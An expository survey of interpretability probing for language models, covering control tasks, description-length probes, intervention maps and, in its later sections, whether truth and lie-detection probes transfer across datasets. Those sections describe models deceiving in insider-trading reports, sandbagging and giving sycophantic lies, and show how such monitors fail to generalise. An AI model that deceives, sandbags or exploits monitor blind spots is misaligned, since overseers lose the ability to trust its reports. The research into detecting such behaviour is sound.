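Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well a probe could learn something that the network can't have represented. In their main example, the real task is to label words in English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on this only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

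The results for the first layer of ELMo above its input layer were:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points better at memorizing. Its small advantage may therefore come from the probe rather than the layer. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, is a popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not reliably make the networks more selective.

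Even a linear probe can memorize many labels. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe with a constant term can separate any 4,097 points, whatever their labels, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. Marks and Tegmark's basic set of city statements has 1,496 examples, so a linear probe on a layer of that size could fit them even if the "true" and "false" labels were random. The probe's simplicity is therefore informative only if the probe also succeeds on statements it wasn't trained on.

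Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one appears better. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The higher accuracy may only reflect a clearer record of each word in the first layer, so Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. They also note that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table with a fallback guess for new words, so the task has little in common with natural language. They prefer to change the representation instead of the labels, for example by replacing each contextual activation with a fixed vector for the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two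 kinds of control are equivalent if both are suitably random.

The right control for truth isn't obvious. We could flip a coin for each city to label all statements about it true or false, then train the probe on some of those statements and test it on others about the same cities. This would measure how well the probe memorizes cities, but a probe that tracked text likelihood could still be highly selective. There is also no rule for weighing accuracy against selectivity. In another of Hewitt and Liang's tasks, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a simple probe had an accuracy of 89.0% and a selectivity of 6.6, while a neural network had 92.3% and −0.7.

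### Counting the cost of learning a probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a probe's accuracy and the effort of learning it into one number, measured in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message.

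If they already shared a probe $p$, Alice could send the labels using about

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits, which is the probe's total loss. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 95% costs 0.07 bits, and one to which it gives 50% costs a full bit. But Bob doesn't have the probe. Sending 4,096 weights at 16 bits each would take 65,536 bits, far more than sending 1,496 true-or-false labels directly.

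The online code avoids sending the weights:

1. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
2. Alice and Bob both train a probe on those labels. They have agreed on its form, the training algorithm and the random seeds, so they get identical probes.
3. Alice uses this probe to send the next block of labels.
4. They both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until Bob has every label.

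If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 true-or-false labels and two layers:

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total |
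|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.30 | 180 | 0.60 | 360 |
| All | | | **420** | | **715** |

Suppose that probes trained on all 1,000 labels have the same final accuracy on layers A and B, and the same loss of 0.3 bits per label. Sending the labels still takes 420 bits with layer A and 715 with layer B, because the probe on layer B needs more examples before it becomes useful. Voita and Titov attribute the bits beyond the final probe's total loss of 300 bits to the probe itself, which gives 120 bits for layer A and 415 for layer B.

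They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a neural network with two hidden layers as the probe. The code lengths in this table are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control | Online code, part of speech | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

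On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels needed a code 1.75 times as long. Layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, while the code for layer 2 is about 20% longer. The random seed changed which of these two layers ranked higher by accuracy, but not their order by code length. Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On labelling grammatical relations, first-layer probes were 94.0% accurate for a trained ELMo and 90.3% for one with random weights above the input layer, but the random network's code was 43% longer.

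Code length is a clear improvement on accuracy, but it still depends on the family of probes. In the toy case with two activations and a product, a linear probe needs an average of at least 1 bit per label if the examples come in random order. A probe that can multiply the activations learns the rule after a few labels and can encode the rest with almost no additional bits.

The order of the examples also affects the number of bits needed. If Alice sends all the cases with $a_2 = +1$ first, a linear probe becomes confidently wrong about the others, and each of their labels takes more than 1 bit to send until retraining corrects the probe. The same could happen with a truth probe if all the affirmative statements came before the negated ones.

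Alice and Bob could instead use Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, which sends the probe's weights with only as much precision as necessary. It usually gives the same result as the online code, but not always. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code for ELMo's second layer took 55,000 bits with trained weights and 65,000 with random ones. The variational code took 56,800 and 54,300, so the random network scored better.

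We could try to remove the dependence on a decoder family by allowing any computer program as a decoder and counting its length as part of the message. Changing the programming language would then change the length of the shortest message by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number could easily exceed the number of bits needed to send 1,000 labels, so the choice of language could still determine the result. With unlimited examples, the extra bits needed to learn an ordinary probe become negligible per label, leaving only the best loss that its family can reach.

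### Probes shaped like parts of the model

A language model's components can use only certain functions of an activation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) therefore propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that reads the layer. The probe then measures the most information that this component could extract from the layer.

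They applied this to attention heads, the components that move information between words. A head multiplies each word's activation $r_i$ by two matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and computes a score for each pair of words:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i) \cdot (Q r_j)$$

The scores determine how much weight the head gives to word $j$ when it processes word $i$. The probe uses the same formula with newly learned matrices, and predicts the grammatical links between words from the weights. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that the grammatical structure of an English sentence contains 31.2 bits on average. Their probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but much less from an untrained network. When they forced $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, as some earlier probes in effect had, the best result in English fell to 23 bits. Restricting the family of probes in this way can therefore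 miss several bits that the model's own components could extract.

The principle identifies what a component could extract, which may be more than it does extract. When the researchers used BERT's actual matrices instead of learning new ones, no head produced weights that closely resembled the grammatical structure. The heads may extract the structure jointly, or BERT may not use this information when it computes its attention weights.

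Someone applying the principle to truth also has to decide which component of the model the probe should copy. A single neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum and then a simple non-linear function, so a probe that copied it would be nearly linear. All the neurons in that layer together form a small neural network, which could compute the product in the toy case. The remaining layers can do everything the model does after that point. A probe with the same structure as those layers might compute the answer itself, especially if it read an early layer, so its success would be weak evidence of what that layer had already computed. This is the best-motivated of the proposals for someone who wants to know what the model could do with a layer, but it allows a whole series of decoder classes and doesn't identify one as right.

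### Whether interventions avoid the choice

Interventions test what the network does instead of what an outside decoder can read, but they don't avoid the problem of choosing a decoder. To decide which part of an activation to change, researchers still need a map from activations to the variable they are interested in.

A common test is the interchange intervention. Suppose we think a model adds two-digit numbers by first computing whether to carry a one. We run it on "27 + 64", which needs a carry, and on "18 + 11", which doesn't. We then replace the part of the first run's activation that supposedly stores the carry with the same part from the second run, and let the model continue. If the model uses this part as the carry, it should now answer 81 instead of 91. Researchers repeat this for many pairs and calculate how often the model's output matches the prediction.

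The carry is rarely stored in a set of individual neurons. Researchers therefore train a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that converts the activation into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The map acts as the decoder, and in most of this work it is a rotation or another linear function.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

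- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on each activation identifying its input. An unrestricted map can therefore act as a huge lookup table. It identifies the inputs behind the two runs, finds the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and supplies an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network then passes the test for any algorithm. Mutual information is useless for comparing layers for the same reason.

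Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. When the maps were non-linear, language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters passed 100% of the interchange tests, even though their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the experiment covers a case that the theorem doesn't.

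With linear maps, the score for the largest model roughly followed its ability to do the task during training. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

The non-linear maps failed on names that hadn't appeared in training. A perfect map may be hard to learn even if it exists in theory. In another task, the score for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every map tested, which the paper attributes to the limited capacity of even the non-linear map.

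### When a linear map misleads

Restricting interventions to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output.

They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but which no other part of the model reads. Let $g$ be its value, $-1$ for "man" and $+1$ for "woman". Let $n$ be a real feature of the model that makes it choose a plural verb when $n > 0$. Both subjects are singular, so suppose $n = -0.5$ for each. An experimenter now swaps the coordinate $g + n$ from the "woman" run into the "man" run and leaves $g - n$ unchanged:

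| | $g$ | $n$ | $g + n$ | $g - n$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| "Woman" | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| "Man" after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

On its own, the model never uses the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and the gender neuron affects nothing. The swap still changes the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model followed that rule.

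Sutter and colleagues found similar effects in real models. They could control whether Llama-3.1-8B carried a one during addition by using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. Removing those two coordinates only reduced its addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally rely on them, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

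The same could happen with truth. A direction might separate true statements from false ones and also push the model towards the word "TRUE", even if the model doesn't use that separation to produce the word. Sutter and colleagues suspect that steering with a linear probe can have spurious effects of this kind. Such effects might explain why, in Marks and Tegmark's results, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text classified truth badly but still changed the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under corresponding interventions can leave open where the network represents each variable.

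### The reply from explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem but think it is less of a problem than it appears. In their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. If every map is permitted, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They accept this as a minimal notion of implementation because we could learn how to control the network from even a bizarre map.

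A bizarre map doesn't provide a good explanation. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who looks at a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. We might suppose that the child compares the shapes, compares the expressions, and then checks whether the two results agree. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or covered only faces, however well it fitted the original test. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an explanation should predict what a system does with new inputs, and preferably how it will behave after further learning. Maps that don't reflect how the network works are unlikely to do this.

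The failure on unfamiliar names fits their argument. The map accounted perfectly for the data but didn't predict what would happen with names that weren't in it. By this standard, we should keep a map, linear or not, if it continues to work on new kinds of input.

Testing whether maps generalize to new inputs is a good way to reject some of them, but it doesn't single out one class. Two classes may generalize equally well, and the result depends on which new inputs we test. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

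### Claims that name their decoder

None of these proposals identifies a single correct class of decoder, but a claim about a probe can still be objective if it states the class. For example, a paper might report that logistic probes on layer 12 extract at least 0.7 bits about the truth of a given set of statements. It might also report that an online code with a stated order and training method takes 420 bits to send 1,000 of the labels. Anyone can check these claims, and someone who prefers a different kind of probe has no reason to deny them.

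Some claims also cover decoders outside the class that researchers tested. If logistic probes with a constant term succeed, so does any larger family that includes them. But if linear probes fail, a larger family could still succeed, so the failure supports at most a conclusion about linear probes.

Comparisons between layers can depend less on the choice of probe than the accuracy figures themselves do. Pimentel and colleagues mention that some researchers recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for a range of probes. If one layer is more accurate at every level of complexity, the choice of class doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, which layer is better depends on what the information is for. Someone building a monitor needs to know how much a probe within their budget can extract, while someone explaining the model's answer needs to know what its later layers can use.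 The two may reach different conclusions from the same activations and both be right.

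## What failures to transfer between datasets show

Usable information depends on the data as well as the decoder. On a new dataset, a different probe in the family may work best, and the number of usable bits may change. A good score on statements about cities therefore does not, by itself, show how well probes will do on arithmetic or lies.

When a probe trained on one dataset fails on another, some researchers conclude that the model has no general representation of truth, only separate ones for different kinds of question. Others think the model may have a general representation, but the probe missed it by relying on something else in the training data that was easier to use. A low score alone is consistent with both explanations.

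### Why a probe can fail on new data

Let $L_A(f)$ and $L_B(f)$ be the average losses of a probe $f$ on datasets A and B, and let $f_A$ be the probe that training on A produces. If transfer fails, $L_B(f_A)$ is high. Two other quantities help to explain why:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} L_B(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \big[L_A(f) + L_B(f)\big]$$

Suppose a probe $f_A$, trained on dataset A, fails on dataset B. If every probe in the same family has high error on B, $f_A$ could not have succeeded there. If some probe has low error on B but none has low error on both datasets, the labels in B can be predicted, but not by a probe that also works well on A. If some probe has low error on both, a probe that transfers exists, but training on A didn't find it.

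In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Angelos Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUROC was 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the layer contained linear information that the first probe missed. The two probes may have learned different things because the model can judge a two-city statement by checking each fact separately, without counting. But some failures had a simpler cause than a difference between datasets. When the prompt asked whether equations with three operations were correct, even a probe trained on such equations scored only 0.59 on new ones.

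Changing the prompt can be enough to make a probe fail. Poulis and colleagues found that adding "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put the same true and false statements into short conversations. Probes trained on bare statements worked well on two 8-billion-parameter models when the conversation ended with the lie, but very poorly when small talk followed it.

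Accuracy on the longer conversations rose sharply when every conversation ended with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether it contained lies. A phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from making the last tokens alike. The original failure to transfer is poor evidence that the model has separate notions of truth for conversations with and without small talk.

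### Scores that mislead

The right baseline for a transfer score can be lower than 0.5. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a decoder learned from only the wording of statements that one number was larger than another. It then got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers tend to come first in true statements, and "smaller" reverses that pattern. On the same test, published truth probes had accuracies of 0.07 for Llama-2-13B and 0.55 for Llama-2-70B. The Llama-2-70B result looks like guessing, but it is far better than the wording alone would produce.

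Perfect transfer can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Rift* (2026) trained each probe on honest answers and lies about one subject (geography, science or history), using 12 facts per subject. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two subjects. But the study did not test transfer to other formats, so the probes may have relied on a template that all three subjects shared.

### Two domains on two axes

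A probe that succeeds on every dataset may still not have found a shared representation. Suppose a layer has three activations, and the model stores truth in the first for domain A and in the second for domain B. Let $y$ be $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and let each $e$ be random noise, either $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. The last two rows show two possibilities for a third domain, C.

| Domain | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Score along $(1,0,0)$ | Score along $(1,1,0)$ |
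|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $y$ | $e_2$ | $e_3$ | $y$ | $y + e_2$ |
| B | $e_1$ | $y$ | $e_3$ | $e_1$ | $y + e_1$ |
| C, if it has its own axis | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $y$ | $e_1$ | $e_1 + e_2$ |
| C, if truth is a shared sum | $\tfrac{y}{2} + e_1$ | $\tfrac{y}{2} - e_1$ | $e_3$ | $\tfrac{y}{2} + e_1$ | $y$ |

A difference-of-means probe trained on A has the direction $(1,0,0)$. Its score on B is pure noise, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe trained on B has the perpendicular direction $(0,1,0)$. Training on equal amounts of both gives $(1,1,0)$, and this probe classifies every statement in both domains correctly because the noise is never large enough to change the sign of the score.

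We could call $(1,1,0)$ a general truth direction, or say that the probe adds two unrelated variables. Results on A and B can't settle which description is better, because the activations are the same either way.

Testing the joint probe on domain C, which it wasn't trained on, can show whether the domains share a truth variable. The probe will work on C if the model uses the sum $x_1 + x_2$ for truth in general, but will perform at chance if C has its own axis. In the second case, retraining on all three domains would give $(1,1,1)$, which works on all three. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so a joint probe can combine many separate variables, and its success on the domains it was trained on is weak evidence that they share one.

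Training a probe on domains A and B and testing it on a held-out domain C is also an imperfect test of whether the model has a variable shared across domains. Success is weak evidence if C closely resembles A. The probe could also fail on C even if the model has a shared variable, because training on A and B favoured other activations.

### Seven tasks with different directions

The best-known evidence for separate representations comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They gave three models of up to 8 billion parameters questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They used another language model to label each answer as correct or incorrect, then trained linear probes to predict this label from the answering model's activation at the end of the answer.

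In Azizian and colleagues' study, the probes transferred fairly well between three datasets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly between most other pairs of datasets. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. When the probes were forced to use few activations, most pairs shared less than 15% of those activations.

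The word "orthogonal" overstates these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Directions with a cosine of 0.3 would be far more alike than random ones, although one could still be a poor substitute for the other.

Training on more tasks didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and so did a more flexible design with 16 small neural networks. Azizian and colleagues then built a probe for each task as a weighted sum of the other six probes, using the new task's own labels to choose the weights. These probes also fell short, just as no weighted sum of the first two axes in the toy example gives the third.

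Training one probe on all seven tasks worked about as well as training seven separate probes and adding their weights, in the way that $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ add up to $(1,1,0)$. This suggests that the joint probe learned little that the separate ones hadn't.

The failures made probes less useful in practice. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a task it hadn't seen. The method that most reliably met this limit accepted only 24% of correct answers.

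But the labels in this study record whether the model's own answer was right. When a model gets a mathematics problem wrong, it often has no better answer available, so the probe may learn signs of difficulty or uncertainty. Those signs could differ between mathematics and biology even if the model had a single representation of whether a statement it reads is true. So the results are better evidence against a general detector of the model's mistakes than against a general truth direction.

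### Transfer in more capable models

Studies that test models on pre-written statements have found more support for a general truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Yuntai Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier probes failed on negated statements more because the models were weaker than because the probes were bad.

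Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, however, so a score of 0.51 would have passed. The results also come from a single layer in each model, so some of the improvement with capability may depend on how far each model's processing had got by that layer.

Transfer from statements to questions is harder to explain if the two kinds of data have unrelated truth directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements could also classify answers to exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on other exam questions.

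The probe's practical benefit was modest. Of the trivia answers that Bao and colleagues sampled, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were correct. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

### From truth types to kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Zhuofan Ying and colleagues, tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that a model has many truth directions. Some work across most domains, some across several, and some in only one. A probe trained on one dataset may pick up a mixture of these directions, so it can fail on other datasets even if a general direction exists.

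The main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B, with logistic probes on layer 33 that read the average activation over a reply. The training data covers five types of truth:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** whether behaviour such as telling a jury the correct information is wrong.

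Another dataset contains what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lies. They recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, then repeated the questions with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Each lie has a control with the same question and biography, in which the user agreed with the model's original answer and the model kept it.

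In another dataset, on "expectation-inverted" lying, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because this is a request for false statements, the dataset labels true statements as lies.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the type it was trained on. Probes transferred well among the five truth types; for example, one trained on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. They scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance. But a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

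The inverted labels help explain the score of 0.28. A probe that detected only truth would learn from them that true statements are lies, and would score 0 on ordinary data. Reversing the actual probe's output would give 0.72, so it had apparently learned something related to truth, but with the opposite sign. If a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, the true statements labeled as lies aren't lies. In that case, the experiment is better evidence about the labels than about whether the model represents truth.

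The same labels make the joint probe harder to interpret. It must flag true statements when the prompt asks for dishonesty but not in ordinary prompts, so it can't be detecting truth alone. It might detect whether a reply goes against what the prompt called for, or add up separate signals, as in the toy example.

The failure on sycophantic lying doesn't have this problem, but the model may believe some of its new answers. A confident expert might have changed the model's mind, in which case a truth probe would be right not to flag the answer.

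### Why one measure of similarity predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer. Their measure compares the directions of two probes, $w_A$ and $w_B$, using the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations in the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Across pairs of datasets, this "Mahalanobis" cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$). The ordinary cosine explained 56%.

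The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, including those in which the activations barely vary. Take two probes with the directions $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$. Their ordinary cosine is $-24/26 \approx -0.92$, so they seem to be nearly opposite. But if the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.0001, their Mahalanobis cosine is

$$\frac{1 - 25 \times 0.0001}{1 + 25 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.995$$

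and the two probes give almost identical scores. This matters in real models because the data in Llama-3.3-70B effectively varied in fewer than 100 of its 8,192 dimensions.

The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the test domain separates true from false almost perfectly, another probe whose scores closely match it must do well too, which makes the figure of 0.98 much less surprising. We also can't use the measure to forecast transfer to an unfamiliar kind of lie, because we would first need labelled examples of that lie to train $w_B$.

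Low ordinary cosine similarities between two probes, like those Azizian and colleagues report, are therefore weak evidence that the probes detect different things. The transfer failures they report are better evidence because they measured transfer directly.

### What erasure and steering add

Ying and colleagues looked for both general and domain-specific directions. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave them five perpendicular directions that worked well across domains. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a benchmark about insider trading. They then removed the general directions and trained probes on single domains. Most of the resulting directions performed well on their own domain and near chance on the others.

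The simplest version of the toy example can't produce the five general directions. After we remove $(1,1,0)$, the remaining truth signal lies along $(1,-1,0)$, which separates true from false in opposite directions for A and B, so a second joint probe fails. A model with separate variables would need several per domain to produce five general directions, which is possible in a large layer. Probes can also find several perpendicular directions for one variable, because the direction that best reads a variable may differ from the one along which the model stores it, and removing the reading direction can leave part of the stored signal.

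In another experiment, the researchers erased all the linear information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. The probes fell to chance on the erased type, as this method of erasure guarantees. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, so they didn't depend on the erased information. But their transfer became patchy, still working between some pairs of domains and failing completely between others. This is the more informative result, because it suggests that different groups of domains share different directions.

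Steering experiments provided weaker evidence for the general direction. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and measured the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

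These effects change the ratio by only about 5% and 7%. The test also covered only factual questions, which favors directions learned from facts. Still, Ying and colleagues suggest that universal directions may be sums of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones affect the model's output. If that is right, the probe constructs the universal direction, as it would construct $(1,1,0)$ when the domains have separate axes.

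### Whether the training data already held a better probe

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tests the idea that a probe that fails to transfer has learned the wrong direction from data that also contains a better one. Yoo and Skapars trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on examples of deceptive roleplay and tested them on three other datasets. Two concern insider trading, where the model deceives either in a report or when asked to confirm what it did. The third concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

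They described each activation using the 100 directions along which the roleplay data varied most, called principal components. A search then added components one at a time, keeping those that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the roleplay data. Between 8 and 15 components were enough:

| Test data | Ordinary probe | Components chosen with test labels | Components chosen by a language model |
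|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on the confirmation dataset, which left little room for improvement.

The search results are not strong evidence that the roleplay data contained a transferable signal, because the search used labels from the new dataset and AUROC ignores the size of a probe's scores. In the toy example, a probe trained on a finite sample from A will give $x_2$ a tiny weight with a random sign. If the sign is positive, restricting the probe to $x_2$ will produce a perfect AUROC on B, although A contained no information about B's truth. With 100 components to choose from, a search can pick those whose weights happen to have the right sign.

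Another result fits this worry. The roleplay weights did worse than chance on sandbagging when Yoo and Skapars instead chose the components that a probe trained on the new dataset relied on most.

The last column avoids the problem because it uses no labels from the new datasets. For each component, a language model read the roleplay examples with the highest and lowest values, described the difference between them, and rated how well that difference should carry over to other situations. On insider-trading reports, using only the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search. On sandbagging, it closed 25%. This is good evidence that the ordinary probe had missed something useful in its own training data, at least for the reports. The evidence comes from one model and one training dataset, though, and Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether that model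 uses the components.

### Leaving a domain out

Several studies have tried the equivalent of domain C. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe for Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% on eight other datasets. Probes they trained on 41 datasets averaged about 70% on the same eight, which involved kinds of task not in the training data.

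One of the two kinds of probe scored 69% on the eight datasets when they were held out of training, which is well above chance, but 79% when the training data included them. The held-out score should also be compared with the accuracy of asking the model directly whether an answer is correct. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, asking gave an accuracy of 72.7%, only slightly below the better probe's 73.9%.

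Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a larger benefit from varied training data. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. Probes trained on several datasets, excluding the one used for testing, scored 0.73 to 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models. For Mistral-7B, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.81. In three GPT-2 models, the same method scored at most 0.56, but these models were smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the study can't separate the effects of size and tuning.

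The averages omit a fifth dataset, HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. Cho and colleagues interpret this as a failure of "orientation, not of absence", and they left HaluEval out because its format differs so much from TruthfulQA's. But a held-out test should include unfamiliar formats, and we would also expect an AUROC of 0.99 after retraining if HaluEval had its own axis.

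These successes don't directly contradict the failures that Azizian and colleagues found with the same kind of test. Cho and colleagues averaged results over three question sets, which cover science, common sense and fact-checking, and their probes judged answers that the researchers supplied. Azizian and colleagues included mathematics and used the model's own answers. Their probes, too, transferred between general-knowledge datasets. Together, the studies support the idea that many factual questions share a representation, but they give little reason to expect the same probe to work on a very different task.

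The joint probe from Ying and colleagues only partly meets the held-out test. It was trained on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, so its success on those two domains is like that of $(1,1,0)$ on A and B. It also worked on three older benchmarks, involving insider trading, sandbagging and roleplay, that were apparently not in its training data. But these benchmarks are an easy test, because probes trained on the truth types alone already did well on most of them.

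A comparison of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, comes closer to a hard test of transfer. Probes trained on four truth types, without any examples of sycophancy, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The probes therefore transfer only weakly from facts to sycophantic answers, and even less after post-training. Two Qwen models showed a similar decline, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily.

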